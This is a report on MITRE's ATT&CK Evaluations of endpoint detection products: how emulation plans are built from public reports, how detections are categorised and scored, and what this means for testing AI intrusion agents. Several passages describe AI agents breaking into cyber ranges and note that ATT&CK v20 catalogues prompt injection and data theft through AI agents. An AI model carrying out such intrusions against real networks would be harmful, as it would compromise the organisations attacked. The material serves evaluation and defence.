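# MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations of endpoint detection products as a precedent for AI intrusion testing

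## What the ATT&CK Evaluations test, and how an AI intrusion test differs

The ATT&CK Evaluations are a series of public tests of computer security products. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, picks a hacking group that has attacked companies or governments, re-enacts the group's intrusions on a test network, and publishes what each product showed at each step. Vendors enter voluntarily and set up their own products. MITRE published the first results in November 2018 and has since completed seven rounds for company networks, the latest in December 2025.

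The Evaluations are also a possible model for AI intrusion tests. In these tests, an AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out its own actions, tries to break into a network and move through it. The network is usually a cyber range, an isolated group of computers built for testing. Both kinds of test involve an attacker, a network, and software that may detect the attack, but the Evaluations assess the software, while an AI intrusion test assesses the attacker.

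### What an EDR product does

Most of the products in the Evaluations are endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. An endpoint is any computer on the network, such as a laptop or a server. The customer installs a small sensor on each one, which records which programs start, what started them, which files they write, and which other machines they contact. The sensor sends these records to a central console, where rules and statistical models search them for signs of an intruder and a human analyst reviews the results.

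An endpoint detection product can record an event, raise an alert about it, or block it. Suppose someone uses an administrator's valid password to copy a file to a second computer and schedules a task to run it. Intruders do this to spread, but IT departments also do it routinely to install updates. If the product only records the event, it produces telemetry, which is data showing that the event happened, without a judgement that it was malicious. An analyst who already suspects a break-in can look up the record, but nothing draws attention to it before then. An alert adds that judgement, and blocking acts on it. If the judgement is wrong, blocking stops the IT department from doing its work, so a vendor needs more certainty to block an event than to raise an alert, and hardly any to record it.

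*Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much logging, alerting and blocking rates can differ. Picus Security analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks that ran in working company networks between January and June 2026. The organisations logged 58% of the attacks and raised an alert for 14%. Picus puts blocking at 69% overall, but at only 37% for actions after the attacker is inside, and at about one in ten for quiet actions such as looking through file shares. Picus sells tools for testing defences, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and its figures cover an organisation's defences as a whole, not EDR products alone. The blocking figure is also higher than the logging figure, so the percentages cannot be successive stages of a single process. The gap between logging and alerting still matters, because a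 buyer who hears that a product "saw" an attack does not know whether the seller means that it logged the attack or raised an alert.

### How ATT&CK orders attacks

ATT&CK, from which the Evaluations take their name, is MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour. It grew out of dissatisfaction with older defences such as traditional antivirus software, which recognises malicious files by their signatures, known patterns in the file. The MITRE technical report *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK™-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) describes how capable attackers get round this by testing their tools on antivirus products before using them and, once inside, working with the administration software already on the machine. It cites the security company FireEye's estimate that in 2015 the median organisation took 146 days to discover an intrusion.

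In 2010 MITRE began to study whether data from endpoints could reveal an intruder who had already got in. Its researchers reasoned that attackers can change their files and internet addresses within days, but their behaviour on a victim's computer stays fairly consistent. From 2013 they built a detailed model of that behaviour, and in 2015 they released it as ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge).

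The catalogue has two main levels. A tactic is the aim of an action, and a technique is how the attacker carries it out. Strom and colleagues illustrate this with an invented intrusion that begins with a deceptive email and ends with the theft of documents. When the attacker installs a program as a background service so that it survives a restart, the tactic is persistence and the technique is "new service". Listing the accounts on the machine falls under the tactic of discovery, copying stored passwords under credential access, and copying files from one computer to the next under lateral movement. The description of the intrusion is about two pages long and has 28 such labels.

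The labels help with product testing because two vendors may describe the same event in different words, and a shared catalogue lets a tester check both descriptions against one entry. MITRE keeps revising the entries. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, added techniques that involve AI, according to the Japanese trade report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). They include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks an AI model's instructions, and the removal of data through AI agents.

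Before it tested any vendor in public, MITRE staged attacks from the catalogue in what it called cyber games. A red team of attackers imitated known groups, while a blue team of defenders tried to find them and work out how far they had got. The games took place on a section of MITRE's corporate network with about 250 machines, so traces of an attack were mixed with those of ordinary office work. The 2017 report already lists evaluating endpoint products as one use of the method.

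### Why MITRE began testing products

According to *EDR und XDR*, a German trade-press article in IT-Administrator, MITRE runs government-funded research centres for public agencies and so cannot sell products or compete with industry. It therefore had no product of its own in the evaluations. MITRE set out to make test results easier to compare. Trifiletti writes in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, the organisation's own account of the programme, that testers had used different methods and that the benefit to the people who use the products was not always clear.

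MITRE published the first ATT&CK Evaluations results on 29 November 2018, according to its *APT3 Evaluation*. They covered seven vendors, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and SentinelOne. Five more vendors entered later, and their results appeared one by one until October 2019. Techzine Global's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* incorrectly puts the launch in 2019, which fits only the later entrants.

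### One round from start to finish

MITRE's threat intelligence team begins each round by surveying current attacks, reading public reports and malware samples, and choosing one or more groups to serve as the adversary. MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that MITRE set up, ran the programme for several years. Its *ATT&CK Evaluations* gives two criteria for the choice: the group should use common ATT&CK techniques, and facing it should push vendors to improve. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, that the team wants each year's test to be harder than the last but does not always get the balance right.

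MITRE then issues a public call for participation. The call for the sixth round, published on 30 January 2024, said the test would cover North Korean attacks on Apple's macOS and behaviour common among ransomware gangs, who lock up a victim's files for money (MITRE, 2024). The results followed on 11 December, a little over ten months later. Vendors can prepare for the rounds in this series, which are open-book tests. They know the adversary beforehand and can read about its techniques in the catalogue. MITRE has also run separate closed-book rounds, in which it withholds the adversary's identity, for managed services, where the vendor's own analysts watch the customer's network.

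Meanwhile, MITRE's red team turns the intelligence into an emulation plan, the ordered script of actions the testers will follow to re-enact the intrusions. Their colleagues build the victim network. Each vendor installs its product there and, as IT-Administrator notes, configures it specifically for the announced scenario.

Then the red team attacks. In the first round it ran two scenarios against each product, both imitating APT3, a China-based group that researchers have linked to the country's Ministry of State Security. MITRE skipped the break-in and assumed the attackers already had access. They explored the machine and its surroundings, raised their privileges, took passwords, moved to other computers, and collected and removed sensitive data. After a simulated pause, they returned through a foothold they had left behind. The scenarios differed mainly in their attack toolkits, one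 commercial and one open-source, so similar behaviour left different traces. Later rounds cover earlier stages of an attack, and in 2025 MITRE for the first time included reconnaissance, the scouting that precedes a break-in.

The testers collect evidence by following the script, which is divided into steps and then into substeps, the smallest attacker actions for which MITRE records a separate result. The 2025 round had 16 steps and 90 substeps, according to Sophos, one of the participants. For each substep, the testers assign a detection category, which describes what the product showed, from nothing to a named technique. They may add a modifier, a tag that marks, for instance, a late detection. Vendors may also make configuration changes to the product after the test has begun, and a modifier marks the detections that depend on such a change.

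These labels yield two summary figures. Visibility is the share of substeps for which a product showed at least telemetry. Analytic coverage is the share for which it also marked the event as suspicious and gave some context. A product that showed at least telemetry for 81 of 90 substeps, and more than telemetry for 63, would have 90% visibility and 70% analytic coverage.

All of this requires the attack to run to its end, so MITRE tests blocking separately, in a protection test. The product's blocking is switched on for that test, and MITRE records where the attack stops.

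According to Trifiletti, MITRE's detection engineers use the review to go through the traces of the attack and establish what a product should have detected and which data would support the finding. Vendors also take part. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* calls the process collaborative and says MITRE Engenuity will work with each vendor independently. A vendor knows its own console and can point to an alert that a tester has overlooked, but taking part also gives it a say in how its own product is assessed.

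MITRE publishes the method and every participant's results for free, without scores or a ranking. It reports the results as counts for each step of the attack. IT-Administrator stresses that every percentage or league table in circulation was calculated by someone else, usually the vendor.

### The rounds so far

The table covers the enterprise rounds, which are for company networks, and leaves out separate tests such as the one for industrial control systems. For the first three rounds, the table uses MITRE Engenuity's year labels, which can be earlier than the year of publication. For example, the Carbanak and FIN7 round is labeled 2020, but its results came out in 2021. From 2022 on, the table uses the year the results came out.

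| Year | Adversaries | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | Windows |
| 2019 | APT29 | Windows |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | Windows, Linux |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | Windows, Linux |
| 2023 | Turla | Windows, Linux |
| 2024 | Ransomware gangs; North Korean state hackers | Windows, Linux; macOS |
| 2025 | Scattered Spider; Mustang Panda | On-premises systems, cloud |

The adversaries include both spies and criminals. In the latest round, MITRE (2025) paired Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks people into letting it past login checks and then exploits cloud services, with Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. It was the first round to include attacks that start and operate inside cloud infrastructure, where much of the activity happens outside a company's own computers.

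By 3 December 2026, the press had reported no results from an Enterprise 2026 round. Field Effect (2026), a company that sells managed detection, announced on 4 May that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations but did not say in which kind of round. MITRE published the results of the two previous enterprise rounds on 11 December 2024 and 10 December 2025, so the lack of reported results is not evidence that the 2026 round was cancelled, even though participation had fallen to 11 vendors by 2025.

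### The reversal of subject and instrument

Any test of this kind yields some measure of detection, for instance the share of the attacker's actions that set off an alert. Call it *D*. It depends on the attacker *a*, the product *p*, the product's configuration *c* and the network *n*:

*D* = *f*(*a*, *p*, *c*, *n*)

Within one round, MITRE holds *a* and *n* fixed by running the same emulation plan against every vendor's product on the same kind of network. Each vendor brings its own *p* and *c*, so any difference in *D* between vendors comes from the product or from how its makers set it up.

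An AI intrusion test examines the attacker. For example, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in which the testers had planted no path for them to find. Testers can measure what the models can do without any detection product, by recording how far the agent got. To learn whether a defender would have noticed, they also need a means of detection, and an EDR product is an obvious choice. The product then serves as the measuring instrument, so *p*, *c* and *n* must stay constant while *a* varies.

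If alerts cover 40% of the attacker's actions in a MITRE round, the product has performed weakly. In an AI intrusion test, the same figure may mean either that the agent is stealthy or that the product is poor at detecting attacks, and testers can't tell which from the figure alone. One remedy is to also run the same product, in the same configuration, against a script whose every action the testers know in advance, such as one of MITRE's emulation plans.

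Tuning the product also affects the two kinds of test differently. In the ATT&CK Evaluations, a vendor that prepares its product for an announced adversary improves its own score, and a buyer can discount the result accordingly. In an AI intrusion test, the product is part of how the agent is measured. If testers tuned it to one agent's habits, that agent would look easier to catch than it would be on a network whose owner had never encountered it.

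## How a named hacking group is turned into a scripted attack

MITRE bases each emulation plan on public reports about a hacking group, and its staff fill gaps in those reports from experience. The larger the gaps, the weaker a result against "APT3" or "Turla" is as evidence about the real group.

### From public reports to an ordered script

Korban, Miller and colleagues (2017) marked their own guesses in *APT3 Adversary Emulation Plan*, which makes it a good example of the process. They collected reports from security companies such as FireEye and Symantec and matched the behaviour in them to entries in ATT&CK. In one 2014 attack, for instance, APT3's malware scheduled a task so that it would start again whenever a user logged in. ATT&CK lists this technique as "scheduled task", under the tactic of persistence.

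They then sorted the behaviour into three phases. The group first breaks in and sets up a channel to control the machine. It then explores the network, collects passwords and spreads to other computers. Finally, it gathers documents, compresses and encrypts them, and sends them out.

Reports describe the break-ins in detail, down to a fake job application that came with a malicious program, but Korban and colleagues found that direct public observation of the spread through the network was "almost non-existent". MITRE explains in *Adversary Emulation Plans* that many reports analyze malware or describe how attackers got in, but few show how attackers link one technique to the next or what they do at the keyboard.

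Korban and colleagues therefore inferred some of the group's behaviour from its tools. Pirpi, the group's own remote-control program, can list the servers on a network and the users connected to a machine, so they assumed that the group does both. Where they could not infer a behaviour this way, they made best guesses and printed them in italics to separate them from evidence. They found only one source, from 2012, on how the group removed data. They also found only one reported way the group gained higher privileges on a machine, and suggested that testers short of time use other common methods.

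MITRE also partly devised the order of the actions, which it calls the operational flow. The reports rarely showed how APT3 combined its techniques, so MITRE sequenced the tactics using its general experience of staging attacks. The APT3 plan therefore describes a plausible intrusion by someone with the group's habits rather than one that took place.

The testers next have to choose tools, because outsiders may be unable to run the ones APT3 wrote without the matching control server, and those tools may contain hidden functions. Korban and colleagues recommended replacements that do similar things. For APT3's Pirpi malware, they suggested toolkits such as Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for staging attacks. They warned that a replacement usually leaves different traces, including file fingerprints, system calls and network traffic. The test therefore gives a product no credit for recognising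 the signature of APT3's real malware, and a product may raise alerts because it recognises Cobalt Strike, without having noticed anything typical of APT3.

The script also needs a victim network with suitable machines, accounts and files, and MITRE tests this network in advance. The inventory in MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations*, which covers the 2025 round, includes two computers, "preflights" and "preflights2", for validating the victim machines. Without such checks, a faulty account could halt the script, and testers might wrongly attribute the failure to the product.

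### The APT3 round

For the first round, MITRE built a small network in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to AttackIQ's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Of Cyber Security Products* (2019), it consisted of a file server, three test machines and a domain controller, the server that manages logins for a whole network. AttackIQ, which sells software for simulating attacks, counted 56 ATT&CK techniques in the emulation. The two most frequent were the command line and PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Many others only gathered information, such as which accounts, files and services existed.

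The red team used Cobalt Strike for the first scenario and PowerShell Empire, an open-source toolkit, for the second. The intruder's aims were the same in both, so MITRE could check whether a product's success depended on the toolkit. If a product did well only in the first scenario, its rules probably matched traces of Cobalt Strike.

However, PowerShell Empire was a questionable choice for imitating APT3. Korban and colleagues had written that the group tended to use simple tools and made less use of advanced Windows utilities such as PowerShell. Adding Empire as a second toolkit made the test more varied but less like APT3.

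MITRE also noted that APT3 was not known to write elaborate scripts, exploit software flaws after breaking in, or use tools against EDR products, such as rootkits, which hide an intruder deep within the operating system. The first round therefore tested how well products could record and interpret the actions of an intruder who did not interfere with the products. A good result did not show buyers how a product would perform against an attacker who did.

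Both scenarios began with gaining access to a machine and then covered what an intruder does inside the network. Most of the test therefore dealt with the phase in which Korban and colleagues had guessed most, so "APT3" in the results refers to a general style of intrusion as much as to the group's documented actions.

The vendors also had to let the attack continue. Microsoft's *Insights from the MITRE ATT&CK-based evaluation of Windows Defender ATP* (2018) lists the features the company turned off, including antivirus, network protection and exploit protection. An intruder on a customer's network would have had to get past all of them.

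### How the plans changed

For the second round, MITRE chose APT29, a group whose targets appear to match the interests of the Russian state. MITRE's *APT29* draws on 16 public sources and on an open call for contributions, to which Kaspersky, Microsoft and SentinelOne responded. MITRE had already tested products from Microsoft and SentinelOne in the first round, so companies with products in the Evaluations also helped describe the adversary.

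The reports on APT29 described two ways of working. In broad campaigns, the group quickly took what it could and switched to quieter tools if the victim looked valuable. In smaller campaigns, it picked its targets and used a different set of tools. MITRE turned these into two one-day scenarios. On the first day, a user opened a malicious file from a mass email, and the attackers immediately took data, then established lasting access. On the second day, the attackers began with a targeted email, worked slowly towards control of the whole network, and sent the stolen data to public cloud storage.

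These scenarios differed in behaviour as well as in tools, unlike the two APT3 scenarios. MITRE's *Emulation Plan (ARCHIVED)* lists the toolkits Pupy and Meterpreter for the first day and PoshC2 for the second. MITRE picked them because they had similar functions to the group's malware, and noted that other tools could also reproduce the behaviour accurately.

The third round was based on two criminal groups with more specific aims. MITRE's *Carbanak*, which summarises 19 public sources, describes an attack on a bank in which the intruders learn its internal procedures and then transfer money to their own accounts. MITRE's *FIN7*, with 26 sources, describes an attack on a hotel manager's network. The intruders move to an IT administrator's computer, record keystrokes to get a password for an accounting computer, and collect credit card data from that computer's memory.

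This round also introduced a second version of each script for protection tests. In the original version, later steps depend on earlier ones, so a product that blocked the first action would leave nothing else to test. MITRE removed these dependencies so that testers could carry out every step even after a block. The new version yields more results per product, but it no longer resembles a continuous intrusion.

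The 2022 round imitated Wizard Spider and Sandworm, two groups that encrypt their victims' data. Wizard Spider does this for ransom, while MITRE describes Sandworm's aim as destruction. MITRE's *Wizard Spider* has 10 detection steps and six protection tests, and includes source code for software that imitates the group's own. MITRE says there that it adapted the scenario to the tools and resources it had. The Sandworm scenario starts at step 11. In MITRE's *Operations Flow*, it ends with NotPetya, a destructive program that encrypts files and copies itself from machine to machine. SentinelOne (2022) reported 19 steps and 109 substeps for the whole round.

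MITRE based its 2023 evaluation on Turla, a Russia-based espionage group. MITRE (2023) said it chose the group for its stealth, its relevance to many sectors, and the amount of public reporting about it. The emulation included operations in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious code can have the same permissions as the security product. This made the emulated intruder much better placed to hide from the products than APT3 had been.

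The Turla round had two detection scenarios, called Carbon and Snake after pieces of the group's malware. Palo Alto Networks (2024) counted 19 steps and 143 substeps across the two scenarios, and 13 steps in the protection tests. MITRE's *Snake Scenario* covers nine of the 19 detection steps and six of the 13 protection steps, which leaves ten and seven for Carbon.

For 2024, MITRE Engenuity announced "multiple, smaller emulations". MITRE built two of them around the ransomware programs LockBit and CL0P and a third around North Korean attacks on macOS. The ransomware scenarios combined behaviour common to many campaigns, which makes the results relevant to more attackers, but the scenarios resemble any one attacker less closely. MITRE also wrote very short protection tests, which it calls "micros". Those in its *DPRK Emulation Plans* cover attacks on keychains, where macOS stores passwords.

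The individual scenarios were still substantial, with 20 to 40 steps each according to Sophos' *Keeping it real*. Other recent rounds had fewer than 20 steps in total, so Sophos is probably counting something closer to substeps.

The 2025 round returned to named groups, Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda, and used a much larger network than the first round. The detection part ran on 14 virtual machines, of which 11 stood in for a company's own computers and three were in its cloud environment. They included servers for email, files, remote access and single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services. MITRE also added an unmanaged desktop that the vendors could not access, so products had to detect an attacker there from what the attacker did to the computers and services they could observe. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* judged that the changes brought the network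 close to a real one. The scenarios also covered reconnaissance.

The participants' counts for the detection tests show how the length of the scripts varied:

| Round | Steps | Substeps | Count published by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2022, Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 19 | 109 | SentinelOne |
| 2023, Turla | 19 | 143 | Palo Alto Networks |
| 2025, Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda | 16 | 90 | Sophos |

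When a round has more substeps, each miss lowers the visibility score by less. One missed substep lowered visibility by 0.7 percentage points in 2023 and by 1.1 points in 2025, when there were fewer substeps. Having more substeps does not make a round harder, because MITRE decides how finely to divide an action.

### Human operators and Caldera

The evidence suggests that human operators attacked the products in the Evaluations, although it is stronger for some rounds than for others. The attacks could be mistaken for automated ones because MITRE also develops Caldera, a program that can carry out a scripted attack automatically, and has released Caldera versions of several emulation plans.

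The process of turning a named hacking group into a scripted attack is clearest for APT29 and Turla. Kaspersky's *Evaluation details*, written around the time of the APT29 round, reports that MITRE's experts carried out the attacks manually and needed three days per product. MITRE offered the Caldera version of that attack to organisations that wanted to test products themselves on their own networks. MITRE's *CALDERA plugin* also contains the behaviour from the APT3 round for users to replay.

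MITRE added the Caldera versions of the Turla plans after the 2023 round. According to MITRE Engenuity's *Tinker Turla Soldier Spy*, the Caldera agent in these versions replaces "the red team operator", which implies that a person did that job in the original test. The operator acted as both victim and attacker, logging in and opening malicious files as an unsuspecting user would, and sending orders to the implants, the programs an attacker leaves on a victim's machine.

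The traces an attack leaves also depend on which software carries it out. In earlier conversions, Caldera's agent replaced the implants, so automating the operator's work changed the traces too. For Turla, MITRE Engenuity kept the implants it had built for the round and automated only the operator's work. It considers the result almost identical to the original attack.

The evidence for the other rounds is indirect. MITRE's public versions of the Carbanak and FIN7 plans include a notice that nobody has tested them with Caldera's plugin for running such plans, so Caldera probably did not carry out the original attacks. MITRE's *LockBit Emulation Plans*, from the 2024 round, and *Scattered Spider Emulation Plans*, from the 2025 round, both call the script a red team playbook and describe it as the main document for carrying out the attack. These descriptions fit a human operator, though software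 may have handled some of the steps.

### How realistic the attacks are

MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* argues that emulation "makes it real" because the testers use techniques, tools and goals inspired by an attacker's, in a logical order. The claim is largely fair for single actions, since most of them come from reports of actual intrusions, but it is harder to defend for the intrusion as a whole.

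MITRE can only re-enact what others have published, and attackers read the same reports. In its plan for APT29, MITRE notes that the group gradually modified one of its toolsets to evade published intelligence about its operations. A plan based on this intelligence therefore contains the behaviour the group had most reason to abandon. The choice of groups is biased in a similar way, because MITRE cannot write a plan for a group that nobody has described in detail. It chose Turla partly because the group had been widely reported on.

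The tests also compress time. Korban and colleagues write that APT3 sometimes stayed in a network for very long periods without removing any data. MITRE fits an intrusion into a day or a few days and represents the waiting with a simulated time lapse. An analyst on a customer's network may have to connect a stolen password with a login weeks later, but in the test the two events may be hours apart and appear close together in the product's console.

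The script does not respond to the defender either. In the detection tests, blocking is off, so there is little to respond to. In the protection tests, the red team moves on to the next test after a block, whereas a real intruder might try another way in. APT3 prepared for discovery by leaving two to four backdoors on the first machine and at least five versions within the next few machines, each with its own control channel. A fixed script can have the red team install several backdoors, but it cannot show whether a defender who removed one would find the others, or what the group would do next.

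AttackIQ and Kaspersky both pointed out that the early rounds also had no background activity, so almost everything on the machines was part of the attack. *AttackMate* (2026), a paper on attack emulation, warns that detection becomes trivial and the results misleading when an attack's traces are too easy to identify. MITRE added harmless activity in 2024, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*.

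The public plans also allow shortcuts outside the victim network. MITRE's *Scenario 1 Infrastructure*, the instructions for re-creating the Wizard Spider attack, describes its attacker servers as a bare minimum. A closer imitation of the group would use several servers of each kind, with scattered internet addresses. With fewer servers, a defender who identifies one suspicious address may uncover a larger part of the operation.

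Most of these simplifications make the attacker easier to detect. Vendors also know beforehand which adversary MITRE will imitate, though not which techniques it will select, as MITRE's technical lead Lex Crumpton told Dark Reading in *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*. The substitute tools may make detection harder, because a product could recognise a group's real malware immediately but miss a new imitation of it. On balance, a good result is better treated as evidence of what a product can detect under favourable conditions than as a forecast of what it will detect on a customer's network.

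### What a fixed script makes possible

These limits let MITRE repeat the same attack against every product. If the red team were free to adapt, it might switch methods after one product caught it stealing passwords, but it would have no reason to switch against a product that missed the theft. The two products would then have faced different attacks, and nobody could compare them action by action. With a fixed script, the testers also know what happened and when, so if a product shows nothing for a substep, they can count this as a miss without first establishing whether the attacker did anything.

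Even so, the number of relevant actions can differ between products. ESET's *Hunting down Sandworm and Wizard Spider* reports that 15 of the round's 19 steps and 90 of its 109 substeps applied to ESET's product. The product detected 75 substeps, which is 83% of those that applied and 69% of the total. It would be unfair to count the 19 substeps that didn't apply as misses, but a buyer who compares the 83% with a figure for a product that faced all 109 is comparing results from different sets of actions.

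Outsiders can also repeat the attacks. MITRE's *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview* describes a public collection of the plans. Each plan has a referenced intelligence summary, an operational flow, and step-by-step procedures in human-readable and machine-readable formats. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation* offers a wider selection of plans, including "micro" plans for small sets of behaviour that several groups share.

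For Mordor Labs' *APT29 Evaluations*, researchers built a network similar to the one in the second round, followed MITRE's plan, and released the recorded telemetry so that others could develop detection methods. MITRE's *Getting Started* estimates that the cloud network for the 2024 round costs about $2,500 a month if all the machines run continuously, which is moderate, at least for a well-funded laboratory.

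AI intrusion testers who calibrate their detection product with one of these plans need to know which version they are running. The machine-readable Carbanak plan includes only selected steps because MITRE wrote the scenario before settling on the library's format. According to MITRE's overview, the machine-readable FIN7 plan includes every step of both scenarios, but the *Machine-Readable FIN7 Emulation Plan* links its procedures only to the first scenario and has a section on skipped procedures. A tester who ran it without consulting the human-readable version could count actions that never took place as missed detections.

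## How detection categories score what a product showed

MITRE's testers sort what the product showed at each substep into a detection category. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, collected MITRE's definitions for the first four rounds and notes that the categories mainly reflect how much context a product gives its user.

For example, an intruder with high enough privileges can copy login details from the memory of LSASS, the Windows program that checks users' passwords. ATT&CK lists this technique as OS credential dumping, under the credential access tactic.

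### The six categories of 2018

MITRE used six main categories in the APT3 round. Applied to the password theft, they would work roughly like this:

| Category | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing relevant, or only an alert about a different action |
| Telemetry | A record that a program had read the memory of LSASS |
| Indicator of compromise | A match with a known file fingerprint, tool name or internet address |
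| Enrichment | The record, plus a tag such as "credential dumping" from a simple rule |
| General behaviour | An alert, based on more complex logic, that something suspicious had happened, perhaps with the tactic |
| Specific behaviour | An alert, based on more complex logic, that identified credential dumping and gave details |

MITRE accepted only evidence that the action had taken place. If a product analysed the intruder's program and listed everything the program could do, including stealing passwords, the list did not count as telemetry, because the program might never have stolen any. An alert that went off at the right moment but concerned another action did not count either.

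Enrichment was harder to separate from the two behaviour categories, general and specific. MITRE chose enrichment if the result came from a rule of the form "if X, tag with Y", even if that rule produced an alert that named the technique. For either behaviour category, it required more complex logic, such as a rule that followed a sequence of related events. Two products could therefore show an analyst the same words and receive different categories because their makers had written the rules differently. This difference may matter to an engineer, since simple rules can be easier to get around.

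### The ladder of 2019 and its later changes

For the APT29 round, MITRE dropped the indicator and enrichment categories and placed three new ones above telemetry: general, tactic and technique. A general detection marks an event as suspicious or malicious with little or no explanation. A tactic detection adds why the attacker did it, and a technique detection adds how.

Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) illustrates these categories with the password theft. A product earns a "general" rating if it flags the credential-stealing tool as suspicious, a "tactic" rating if it also connects the tool with credential access, and a "technique" rating if it specifies that the tool took the credentials from LSASS memory.

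The 2019 round also had a category for findings by a vendor's own analysts. In 2020, MITRE removed that category and added "not applicable" for machines on which a vendor had said beforehand that it would not install a sensor.

MITRE also changed how it scored alerts. In 2018, a product had to raise a visible alert to earn either behaviour category. In 2019, MITRE recorded alerts with a separate modifier, so a product could earn "technique" for a description that never appeared as an urgent notification. MITRE removed this modifier in 2020. NSFOCUS thinks the change suits ATT&CK, which catalogues behaviour without grading how dangerous it is.

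In 2024, MITRE dropped telemetry as a category. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE wanted to prioritize detections that defenders can act on over raw data. A product now received credit only if it identified an event as suspicious or malicious on its own.

Sophos lists five categories for the 2025 round and describes the upper three as alerts:

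- Technique: the alert covers who, what, when, where, why and how.
- Tactic: the alert covers the same points except how.
- General: the alert covers who, what, when and where, but does not link the activity to the right tactic or technique.
- None: the attacker's action succeeded, but the product raised no alert about it.
- Not assessed: MITRE could not evaluate the substep, for instance because of a technical problem or an unsupported platform.

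A product that recorded the password theft without raising an alert would have been scored "telemetry" in 2023 and "none" in 2025. Even before that change, a product could show some evidence and still be scored "none". Trend Micro's *The Storybook Approach to MITRE ATT&CK* points out that "none" meant the evidence had not met MITRE's criteria.

### Late and inherited detections

In 2018, MITRE used three modifiers: delayed, tainted, and one for configuration changes.

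MITRE used the modifier "tainted" for detections that a product had linked to an earlier one. Suppose a product raises an alert about a malicious program, which then starts an ordinary Windows tool to look up the computer's network settings. An analyst would have little reason to examine the second event on its own, but would come across it while investigating the alert if the console linked the two. MITRE recorded the second event as tainted telemetry if the vendor could show the link on screen. It renamed the modifier "correlated" in 2019 and dropped it in 2020. Since then, the labels have not distinguished telemetry that a product connected to an alert from telemetry that an analyst would have had to search for.

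"Delayed" marks a detection that arrives later than the product's normal processing would explain. MITRE's examples from 2019 include a cloud service that recognises credential dumping hours after the theft, and vendor analysts who write an alert three hours after the attack. MITRE did not use the modifier for delays caused by routine data transfer or connection problems on the test network.

The 2019 round distinguished delays caused by human work from delays caused by further computer processing. The distinction matters to buyers because they can expect the software to take about as long on their own networks, while delays that depend on people vary with how many are on duty. For 2024, Palo Alto Networks published two different accounts of the delay modifier. Its guide quotes MITRE's definition, which refers to additional processing, but its article *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* says that a person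 had to add to an automatically generated event. The guide is the better authority because it uses MITRE's own wording.

Modifiers do not affect the usual coverage figures. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, point out that a product whose detections were all delayed scores the same as one with no delays, and that the delay modifier does not show how long the delay was. They propose a separate quality score, the share of visible substeps without a delay or configuration change. If a product showed something for eight substeps, two of them late, its quality score would be 75%.

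### From labels to percentages

Shen and colleagues describe four figures that MITRE used to summarise a product's results in the earlier rounds. Let *N* be the number of substeps, *T* the set of substeps for which the product showed telemetry, and *A* the set for which it showed a general, tactic or technique detection. Vertical bars denote the number of substeps in a set, and *T* ∪ *A* is the set of substeps in *T*, *A* or both.

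Visibility = |*T* ∪ *A*| / *N*

Telemetry coverage = |*T*| / *N*

Analytic coverage = |*A*| / *N*

Detection count = the number of all detections across the *N* substeps

MITRE gave the first three as counts, such as 152 of 174 substeps. Dividing by *N* turns them into shares.

Three different percentages can correctly describe the same performance, depending on which detection categories are counted. Suppose a product faces ten substeps. It shows nothing for two, only telemetry for four, a general detection for one, a tactic detection for one, and a technique detection for two. Its visibility is 8/10, or 80%, and its analytic coverage is 4/10, or 40%. Its technique-level coverage, which counts only technique detections, is 2/10, or 20%.

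The detection count could be higher than the number of substeps because MITRE used to record several detections for one action. Cybereason's *The Round I MITRE ATT&CK Product Evaluations* explains that this happened in the APT3 round when a product detected a technique in more than one way. Suppose the invented product also stored telemetry for the four substeps on which it scored higher than telemetry. It would then have eight telemetry detections and four in higher categories, a detection count of 12 for ten substeps.

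Products often received more than one detection for the same substep. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, 29 vendors each faced 174 substeps, and Shen and colleagues counted 7,350 detections across the 5,046 combinations of vendor and substep. A high count could mean that a product offered several independent ways to notice an action, or that its console showed the same information in several places.

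From the 2022 round on, MITRE recorded only the detection with the most context for each substep. The invented product's four technique, tactic and general results would replace the telemetry for those substeps, so its telemetry coverage would drop from 80% to 40% although the product had not changed. Its visibility and analytic coverage would stay the same. Its detection count would be eight, equal to the number of visible substeps, so MITRE no longer needed a separate count.

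Readers also have to check which denominator an author uses. Shen and colleagues calculate analytic coverage as a share of the visible substeps, not of all substeps. By their formula, the invented product scores 4/8, or 50%, instead of 40%. They give FireEye a visibility of 78.2% and an analytic coverage of 90.3% in the 2020 round. The second figure can be higher only because its denominator is smaller. As a share of all substeps, FireEye's analytic coverage was about 71%.

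### Telemetry as detection

Vendors disagreed early on about whether recording an action counted as detecting it. Trend Micro reported 91.79% "overall detection" in the APT29 round, or 123 of the 134 substeps. It listed 107 telemetry detections but only 28 alerts. The company argued that telemetry is critical, whereas alerting is configurable. A customer can add rules to a product that raises too few alerts, but those rules cannot find events the sensor never recorded.

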